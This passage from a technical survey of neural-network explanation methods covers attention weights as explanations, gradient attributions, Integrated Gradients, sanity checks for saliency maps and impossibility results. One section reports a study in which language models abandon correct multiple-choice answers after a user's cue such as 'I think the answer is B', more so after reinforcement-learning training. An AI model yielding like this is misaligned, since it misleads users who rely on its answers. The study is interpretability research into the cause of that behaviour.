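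However, the effects were often tiny. In the networks with recurrent encoders, erasing the top sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. This is partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention it in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith ranked hidden states by attention weight and erased them in that order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared this order with a random one and with two others, one based on the gradient with respect to each attention weight and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention usually needed fewer erasures than the random order. But in all 16 networks whose encoders mixed information between positions, the plain gradient order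 beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as attention beat it.

The results also depended on how much the encoder mixed information between words. When the encoder was recurrent and attention applied to single words, the predicted class often changed only after a large part of the text was erased, far more than the few words a heatmap would highlight. The class changed much sooner when the encoder combined only neighbouring words. With no encoder, attention performed about as well as gradients or better, though the product of the two was often better still.

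These results are harder to dismiss than those from the searched-for weights, because each erasure starts from the model's own weights and removes one item at a time. They still depend on a strict definition of importance, under which a hidden state that strongly raises the probability of the second-best class counts as unimportant if erasing it leaves the winning class unchanged.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different measure. They ranked each text's hidden states by attention weight, then estimated how much information the states at each rank, taken across all texts, contained about the model's output. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, higher-ranked states consistently tended to contain more information. The ranking was unreliable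 when the weights were nearly equal.

A hidden state can contain information about an output without causing it. After the model mixes information across tokens, many hidden states may contain enough information to predict the answer, and the model need not depend on any one of them. The estimate also describes averages over a dataset, so it cannot show whether the attention map for a single review is reliable.

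### What "explain" means, and for whom

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "explain". Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers use the word for a plausible account of a decision, much like the reasons people give for their own past actions. In this sense, a second plausible account does not refute the first. Only studies with people can show whether attention maps are plausible, and neither Wiegreffe and Pinter nor Jain and Wallace ran any.

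If an explanation has to identify the words responsible for a prediction, it is a serious problem that very different attention maps can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree, and say that their own adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. The two papers are closer on this question than their titles suggest. The LSTM's attention weights can highlight relevant words without reliably showing how the model reached its prediction.

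Serrano and Smith's experiments test only how well attention weights reflect the importance of hidden states to the final decision. Poor results also count against using attention to explain which words mattered, because weights that misrank the hidden states can hardly be trusted to rank the words behind them. Good results, such as those of Wen and colleagues, don't establish that attention identifies the important words, because a hidden state may not represent the word at its position.

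Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had overlooked the practical question of who wants the explanation and why. In most of the papers they reviewed, the implied user was a developer who wanted to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction. Developers need faithfulness far more than plausibility, because they are looking for errors that may make no sense to a person. Bastings and Filippova saw no good argument for using attention for this purpose. They recommended saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, which were designed to score input words and typically cover the whole computation from the words to the output rather than one step of it.

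Researchers often judge attention weights by how well they agree with gradients, which raises the question of why they don't use the gradients instead. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass. Developers can also train a model to put little attention on words that it demonstrably relies on.

One objection is that classification was the wrong task for testing attention. Translation quality drops substantially when the attention weights are made equal, so attention clearly matters more there. Bastings and Filippova accept this, but they cite a translation study in which saliency methods matched words across languages better than attention did.

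Their recommendation is limited to this user and this goal. They support studying what attention does inside a network as a separate aim. They also mention an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. They acknowledge that saliency is an incomplete answer, since some of its methods are unreliable and a list of word scores shows little about how the words interact.

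### Interventions in language models

Language models have many layers and heads, so researchers can no longer test a single set of weights just before the output. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) concludes that attention patterns cannot be treated as stable relations between words, because hidden states in later layers no longer correspond to individual tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers can never establish causes by looking at weights, and have to alter the heads and observe the result. It cites evidence that the heads with the highest average weights do not necessarily matter most to performance.

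Conversely, *All for One* (2025) found that heads that consistently predicted the right answer in mental arithmetic had attention maps with no clear pattern apart from a heavy weight on the first token. Averaging over heads is therefore risky, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that attention-based methods had been accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others. Their own method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. When they used its scores to cut unimportant passages from the material given to several models, the models answered questions better.

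Dangal and Shakya's July 2026 experiment is also an intervention of this kind. They added the same constant to the scores of nearby function words in all layers and heads. This raised the weight on those words by 16% to 24% but brought no consistent improvement. The increase was small in absolute terms. In a Llama model with about 1.2 billion parameters, the average weight on such a word rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

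The signs of harm in a larger Llama model come from only two random seeds. In OPT-1.3B, losses at longer distances offset gains of up to 2.8 percentage points at short ones. But inserting real commas at clause boundaries helped the larger Llama model rank the right word higher. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain, and that how much attention they receive matters little.

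The models had between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and the intervention pushed every attention head in the same direction regardless of its role. The test also concerned a different sense of "explain" than the classifier studies did. It measured whether average attention to function words controls how well a model uses its context. An attention map of one prediction could be faithful even if raising the weights it shows would not improve the model.

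Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a much larger effect when they changed attention in selected layers. They studied why language models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They compared versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from before and after the last stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning, and found that the later versions were more easily swayed by such cues. They then ran each version with the other version's attention weights for the same prompt in six middle layers, leaving all other computations unchanged.

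Swapping the attention weights moved each version's susceptibility to the cue 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. For example, if a cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 30 percentage points in one version and 40 in the other, a 70% shift would bring the first to 37. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. The imposed weights came from a closely related model processing the same text, so they were far less artificial than shuffled weights or weights found by search. This answers much of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection.

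Choosing the right layers was essential, although the control experiments had to be redone. In Tulu, some of the first random sets of layers moved behaviour as much as the chosen six. Gupta and colleagues traced this to one later layer in those sets, which contains a head that also strongly affects the answer. They then drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out the layers already known to matter, and all of these moved behaviour by less than 30% of the difference. The main result still rests on one pair of versions per model, small sets of questions and a narrow kind of task.

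It shows that attention weights can be a large part of the cause of a model's behaviour, but a person may not be able to read that cause from an attention map. Some heads put their strongest weight on the letter of the suggested answer. This could be why the model chose that answer, but the letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option. When Gupta and colleagues scaled the attention to the cue in these heads alone, Tulu's behaviour did not move towards the other version's, and OLMo's moved less than halfway.

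## What an input gradient measures

An input gradient reflects a network's whole computation, from the embeddings to the output score, but describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. Much of the work on gradient explanations since 2013 has tried to use this local sensitivity to estimate a word's contribution to the prediction.

### All the derivatives in one pass

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values:

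score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here w₁ is the change in the score when x₁ rises by one. Very close to any given input, a deep network is almost linear, and the input gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation. If the derivative for one number in the embedding of "golden" is 0.3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. For a larger change, the approximation may be badly wrong.

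Estimating these derivatives by changing one number at a time would take a separate run of the network for each of the 60 numbers in every embedding, or 300 runs for "golden colour, stale smell". Backpropagation computes all 300 with one forward pass, which stores each layer's results, and one backward pass. The backward pass starts at the score and moves towards the input one layer at a time, multiplying the derivative so far by that of the next layer down. Most of this computation is the same for all 300 derivatives, so it is done only once.

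Simonyan and colleagues showed that gradient maps contain real information about images by using them, together with a standard method for separating regions by colour, to draw boxes around objects. Their network had learned only from image labels, not boxes. Its error in a 2013 competition was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

### From 60 derivatives to one score

One way to reduce a word's derivatives to a single number is to take the norm, or overall size, of the gradient. The L1 norm is the sum of the derivatives' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Another way, called gradient times input, is to take the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, which means multiplying each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adding the results.

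Suppose a word has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1):

L1 norm = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

gradient times input = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The norm is large because the score would respond to changes in either number. The dot product is zero because it measures only the response to making the whole embedding slightly longer or shorter, and here the effects of the two numbers cancel. Gradient times input also has a sign, so it can separate words that raise the score from words that lower it, while a norm can't because it is never negative.

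In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show this disagreement in a real BERT classifier. In one film review sentence, "eastwood" has the highest score of any word by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. To find out which method to trust, they planted artificial tokens that determined the label, trained classifiers on the altered data and confirmed that the classifiers relied on those tokens. They then measured what share of each method's top-ranked tokens were the planted ones.

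For BERT, the L2 norm scored between 0.87 and 1.00 in nine settings, and gradient times input between 0.29 and 0.59. A plain average of the derivatives, in which positive and negative values cancel, never exceeded 0.46 for BERT. For an LSTM with a single planted token, gradient times input was perfect on all three datasets, while the L2 norm dropped to 0.37 on one of them. The researchers suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. A formula that worked on one architecture therefore may not work on another.

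Gradient times input has a clear meaning in a linear model, where w₁x₁ is exactly what x₁ adds to the score. But if black pixels have the value 0, their product is always 0, so the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of images often look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the derivatives may fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the input, while the score hardly changes. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. The team found similar swings in an image classifier's derivatives when they altered a photograph too slightly for a person to notice.

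Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum of gradient(x + noise) over n noisy copies

For the rippling function, this gives a value close to 1 if the noise is much wider than the ripples. On photographs, the results looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel value range, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

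The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Its developers inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than plain gradient maps, but they had no record of which pixels the network had used. They acknowledge that a speckled map might accurately describe a network that relies on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would hide that reliance. They also found that adding noise to the training images, which changes the model and not just the explanation, made the maps sharper.

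### When the gradient is flat

A gradient can mislead even when it is perfectly smooth. Take a model with one feature and the output

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, the output, 1 − exp(−5x), rises from 0 to about 0.993. Most of the rise comes early, and the derivative, 5 exp(−5x), falls from 5 at x = 0 to only 0.034 at x = 1. Gradient times input at x = 1 is therefore also 0.034, even though the feature accounts for the entire output. This problem is called saturation, and SmoothGrad with a noise standard deviation of 0.15 raises the figure only to about 0.045.

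Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed measuring the gradient all the way along a path rather than only at its end. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of the features, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

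where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, the score is the distance the feature travels multiplied by its average gradient on the way. In the example, the integral of 5 exp(−5α) from 0 to 1 is 0.993, which is the full change in the output.

The scores always add up to such a difference. Let g(α) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the path. By the chain rule,

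g′(α) = sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the Integrated Gradients scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), so the scores sum to this difference. With a single feature, this determines its score, but with several features it determines only the total, not how the method divides it among them.

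Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. With their formula, 20 points give 0.874 in the example and 100 points give 0.969. They recommend that developers always check for this error by comparing the total with the actual difference in output.

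### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model. They argued that Integrated Gradients satisfies all of the following:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score |
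| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that never affects the output has a score of zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline |
| Linearity | If a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs |
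| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values in the input, and equal values in the baseline, have equal scores |

Plain gradients fail sensitivity (a) when a function flattens out completely before the input value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network using special rules, avoids this problem but fails implementation invariance, because its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

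The paper also uses an earlier economics theorem on cost sharing to argue that only methods that integrate gradients along a path always satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. It claims that, among methods that use a single path, only the one that follows a straight line also satisfies symmetry.

Averaging over several paths gives other methods that meet the same conditions. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the whole output of 1. The Shapley method switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, giving each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". The axioms rule out some clearly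 bad behaviour, but they don't determine which of these divisions matches what a user means by importance.

### Absent compared with what?

The saturation example also shows how much depends on the baseline. The model and the input (x = 1) are the same in every row:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated Gradients score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0 |
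| 2 | 1.000 | −0.007 |

All four scores are correct. Each measures the effect of having x at 1 instead of at a different baseline (0, 0.5, 1 or 2). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, blurred images and paraphrased sentences among the usual baselines. It concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline with the scores.

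Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and produces an output near zero. A black image is a natural choice for object recognition. For text, they used an all-zero embedding, which doesn't correspond to any word. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word.

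The choice makes a large difference in practice. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tried three baselines on BERT, and the table shows how often Integrated Gradients ranked a single planted token first:

| Baseline | Film review sentences | Full film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

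The zero baseline gave the same figures as gradient times input. The mask token was the best choice overall, but the L2 norm of the plain gradient reached 0.99 on all three datasets. The axioms did not guarantee better results on this task. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little.

BERT was pretrained with a mask token, but Madsen and colleagues point out that most language models are trained to predict the next token and have no learned state for a missing word. Their own model is a diffusion model, trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, so they use the mask's embedding as the baseline. This gives the path a meaningful starting point, although the points between the mask and a word still match no token.

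### Explaining the model in use

Like plain gradients, Integrated Gradients needs no retraining and no second model. It takes only repeated gradient calculations, so developers can apply it directly to the network in use, even if someone else designed that network for another purpose.

Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find errors in existing networks. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, the name "charles" had become a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms, which revealed that the architecture was not combining information about atoms and their bonds properly.

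*A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2021) uses Integrated Gradients because it works on existing question-answering networks without an added component for explanations. The researchers removed the highest-scoring words from a passage until the answer changed. For BERT, this took an average of 7.2% of the words, many of which were the answer itself. Of the other removed words, only 22.8% were ones that people had marked as important. The mismatch could come from BERT or from the attribution method. The researchers also took the norm of each word's vector, so the scores no longer had the completeness property.

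### Why this token and not another?

A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a language model makes a new one for every token it generates. A 200-token answer needs 200 attributions, each covering the prompt and all the tokens so far. Sundararajan and colleagues did this earlier for translation and found that the German "und" depended mostly on "and". *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does it for current models by combining the gradient of each new token's logit with attention weights. Diffusion models generate their text over many steps, so Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, extend Integrated Gradients to individual steps and layers.

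Even a separate attribution for each token can be uninformative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input puts most of the weight on "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" instead of "crying". Their solution is to differentiate the difference between two outputs:

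contrastive gradient = gradient of (score of "barking" − score of "crying")

Evidence that supports both words then cancels. With invented gradient times input scores:

| Word | For "barking" | For "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| from | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Comparing two outputs with norms requires subtracting the gradients before taking the norm. If a word's gradient is (3, 0) for one output and (0, 3) for the other, both L1 norms are 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0, but the L1 norm of the difference between the gradients is 6.

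Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentences in which one word determines the correct grammar, such as "teenagers" before "themselves". For both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the predicted word. Ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. Contrastive explanations also helped people guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The grammar test assumes the models rely on the same word a linguist would, so it measures faithfulness only indirectly.

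Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, attribute a model's whole probability distribution, or its uncertainty, instead of one logit. In tests that removed tokens, these attributions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### Tracing real mistakes

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) applied contrastive attribution to ordinary benchmark failures, using wrong answers by small Qwen3 models on instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Four language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked their proposals. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would have put the model back on a correct path. They could build a suitable pair of wrong and alternative tokens for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. For most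 of the rest, they found no such alternative.

They attributed the difference between the two logits using AttnLRP, a form of LRP that works like gradient times input with altered rules for the backward pass. In one case, the smallest model was told to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it used one. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against that choice, but its score showed no such effect in this model, though it did in a larger Qwen3 model.

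For three of the benchmarks, the researchers could use the word scores to identify a likely cause of most failures. In mathematics, they could not explain many of the errors, even after tracing the scores through the hidden layers. The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words. These categories depend on human judgement. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed on whether the scores explained a failure in only 47% to 71% of cases.

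Tan and colleagues also compared methods on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong answer. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient, and the plain gradient never succeeded in 3.3% of cases. Some of the gap may be because the plain gradient scores ignored sign. If they were magnitudes, as in the original method, the top tokens could include ones that had favoured the right answer. AttnLRP did better even though it belongs to the family of methods that Sundararajan and colleagues rejected for failing implementation invariance. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients.

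The team found that the instructions had more negative scores in larger models, meaning that they counted more strongly against the error, and took this as evidence of real improvement. But the scores are shares of the model's preference for the wrong token over the right one, so they would tend to be more negative in any model that prefers the right token. The change in the instruction words' scores is better evidence than the change in the total.

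### Adding second-order terms

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also from April 2026, tries to capture effects that a gradient misses in flat regions. It uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which shows how the gradient itself changes as the input changes. The score of a token is

score = flow × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × masking effect)

The flow term traces attention from the token to the prediction and accounts for the length of the value vectors. The curvature term estimates the size of the token's part of the Hessian from random samples, because the full Hessian would be far too large to compute. The masking effect is the change in the model's output probabilities when the token is hidden.

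Curvature does little to correct for saturation, because where a curve has flattened out, its curvature is usually small as well. In the earlier example, the second derivative at x = 1 is −0.168. Using it with the gradient to estimate the effect of moving x back to 0 gives 0.034 + 0.084 = 0.118, which is closer to the true 0.993 but still far too low. The masking term addresses the problem more directly, since it measures the result of an actual removal.

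The paper tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One test used 2,000 texts, each joining a story passage to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. On a measure of how much weight a method places on the relevant evidence, HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, and Integrated Gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28. HETA clearly ranks higher, but the scale is puzzling because the paper defines the measure as a difference between two shares of a total of one. Since HETA's attribution scores are nonnegative, that difference could never exceed 1.

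Other tests perturbed the input according to each method's scores and measured how much the output probabilities changed. On a task about related words separated by distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J and 9.9 with Llama 3.1 70B, while Integrated Gradients scored 1.87 and 0.13. These tests favour HETA because its masking term already measures how much the output probabilities change when a token is hidden. In the paper's ablations, removing any one of HETA's three terms lowered the results, so masking and the second derivatives each account for only part of the advantage.

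## Where gradient explanations go wrong

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, by Madsen and colleagues, describes gradient explanations as based on the idea that if a slight change to a word would strongly affect the score for "high", the word is one of the reasons for the prediction. This inference can fail because a slight change may not show what the whole word contributes, the score may not represent the model's decision, or the resulting map may not depend on what the model has learned.

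### A slight change is not a removal

In a linear model, replacing a feature's value with its baseline value lowers the score by exactly the gradient multiplied by the distance between the two values. For a smooth nonlinear model, this product is only an estimate, and its error has an upper limit:

error ≤ ½ × M × distance²

Here M is the largest absolute second derivative between the input and the baseline. The estimate is therefore good if the model is nearly linear over that whole distance, not just near the input.

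Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Take two models with one feature, which is either present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0):

A(x) = x

B(x) = 4x − 3x²

A and B both output 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, so removing it lowers either output by 1. But at x = 1 the derivative of A is 1 and the derivative of B is −2. Going by B's gradient, the feature seems to count against the prediction, when it accounts for all of it. Training on examples with x = 0 and x = 1 cannot favour A over B, because their errors on those examples are identical. Text is similar, because a review either contains "golden" or doesn't, so no training review has the word only partly present.

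A feature can also have a large gradient but a small effect on the output. Suppose the output is the larger of two values, 1.0 for "golden" and 0.9 for "amber". The derivative is 1 for "golden" and 0 for "amber", so gradient times input attributes the whole output to "golden". But removing "golden" lowers the output only to 0.9, because "amber" then becomes the larger value. Saturation causes the opposite error, where a feature with a large effect has a tiny gradient.

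### The same predictions with different gradients

Most gradient explanations differentiate the logit of one class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a classifier's predictions don't determine this gradient. Let fᵢ be the logit for class i. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / sum of exp(fⱼ) over all classes

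Now add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit. Since exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(g) × exp(fᵢ), the factor exp(g) multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every possible input. Its logit gradients, however, are different:

gradient of (fᵢ + g) = gradient of fᵢ + gradient of g

Because g can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can be almost anything. In this invented example, each word has only one number in its embedding, and g has a slope of −0.9 for "golden" and 5 for the comma:

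| | "golden" | comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the "high" logit | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the "low" logit | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the "high" logit after adding g | 0 | 5.1 |
| Gradient of the "low" logit after adding g | −1.2 | 5.1 |
| "High" minus "low", before and after | 1.2 | 0 |

The two networks make the same prediction for every review, but an explanation of the "high" logit highlights "golden" in the first network and the comma in the second. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to one logit, because it adds the scores for g to the scores for fᵢ. The axiom of implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, since it covers only networks with identical outputs, and here the logits differ.

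The bottom row of the table shows the way out. When one logit is subtracted from another, g cancels, and so does its gradient. The contrastive explanations of Yin and Neubig, which differentiate the difference between two tokens' scores, are therefore immune to the problem. So is the gradient of a log-probability, because

log pᵢ = fᵢ − log(sum of exp(fⱼ))

and adding g to every logit raises both terms on the right by g.

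Rearranging this formula shows that a logit is the log-probability of the class plus a term that is the same for all classes. Training on labels does not constrain that shared term. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the logits as an implicit model of the data, in which a high logit means that the input looks typical of the class. On this interpretation, the gradient of the dog logit partly describes what would make a photograph look more like a typical dog, whether or not this helps to distinguish dogs from cats. They suspect that gradient maps usually look sensible because this implicit model happens to resemble real data.

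Srinivas and Fleuret's derivation proves that logit gradients can be misleading, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes them so. Since differentiating the difference between two logits takes almost no extra computation, there is little reason to risk using a single logit. The difference also works better than a log-probability when the model is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability equals the gradient of the difference multiplied by the probability of the other class. At 99.9% confidence, the 1.2 for "golden" shrinks to 0.0012, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate gradients this small.

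Removing g doesn't make a gradient reliable. Fine ripples, like those SmoothGrad averages out, barely change a model's loss, so two models can predict almost equally well and have very different gradients even when nothing cancels in the softmax. People can exploit this deliberately. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing predictions.

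### Maps that survive randomization

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers in two ways. In the parameter test, they replaced the learned parameters with random ones, working from the output layer down to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

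Some gradient methods are specific to images. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at certain points in the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the features in the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse map of important regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies the outputs of the two.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed both tests |
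| GradCAM | Passed both tests |
| Guided Backprop | Failed: the maps hardly changed with random parameters, and still covered most of the digit with shuffled labels |
| Guided GradCAM | Failed: the maps hardly changed with random parameters |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Mixed: the signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

In the mixed cases, a person could still make out a bird in the map after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. Multiplying the gradient by the input explains this. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their gradients are random, first (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, −0.6) and then (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5, 0.4). The products are (0, 0, 0.3, −0.6) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.4). Both maps show the same two bright pixels, with their signs flipped, even though the gradients contain no information.

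Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Its output can look like a convincing explanation because people often expect a classifier to rely on an object's edges. The researchers concluded that methods that fail are unsuitable for debugging a model, and that people cannot identify them by looking at the maps.

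Later studies have questioned how much failing a sanity check proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps could both be right. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image showed an espresso beside another object, such as a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, Guided Backprop highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model. However, the comparison was by eye, and it doesn't show that the method responds to the model strongly enough to be useful on ordinary images.

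Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the parameter test. A method that returns random noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Plain gradients are noisy, so part of their success may be unrelated to the learned parameters. Randomizing only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map must leave it blank before and after randomization. In networks with residual connections, information can bypass a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

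Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did. A method can therefore fail the parameter test and still be one of the better predictors of what happens when part of an image is blurred. Their point about intact lower layers is weaker when researchers randomize the whole network, and Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed even then. They object to ranking methods by this test alone, not to the idea that explanations should depend on the model.

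The conclusion also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps stayed similar when the comparison ignored the signs of the values, but became unrelated almost at once when it kept them. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives a more recent example, using an image model with a built-in explanation. The table compares maps before and after full randomization, averaged over 28 images. RISE hides random parts of an image and records the effect.

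| Explanation | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in explanation and RISE barely changed by cosine similarity, but the overlap between their top regions was close to the 10% expected by chance for two unrelated maps. Cosine similarity is close to 1 for any two smooth maps with positive values. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 1.0, 1.0) have a similarity of 0.997, although they disagree about which region matters most. *qZACH-ViT* calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but Integrated Gradients had higher overlap than the built-in explanation and RISE.

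Researchers have tried to repair the parameter test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the original test but drops a common measure of visual similarity because of Binder and colleagues' findings. The test still exposes weak methods. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps from a new method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after randomization. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients caused by the method's nonnegative weights. A failure like this needs such an explanation, while a pass shows only that the map depends on the parameters in some way.

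### Why complete scores can mislead

Integrated Gradients is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this property can make the scores useless to a user who sees only them and wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes moderately. For instance, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval.

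The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is complete. If there are several baselines, the scores add up to the difference from their average output.
- The method is linear in the sense that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about.
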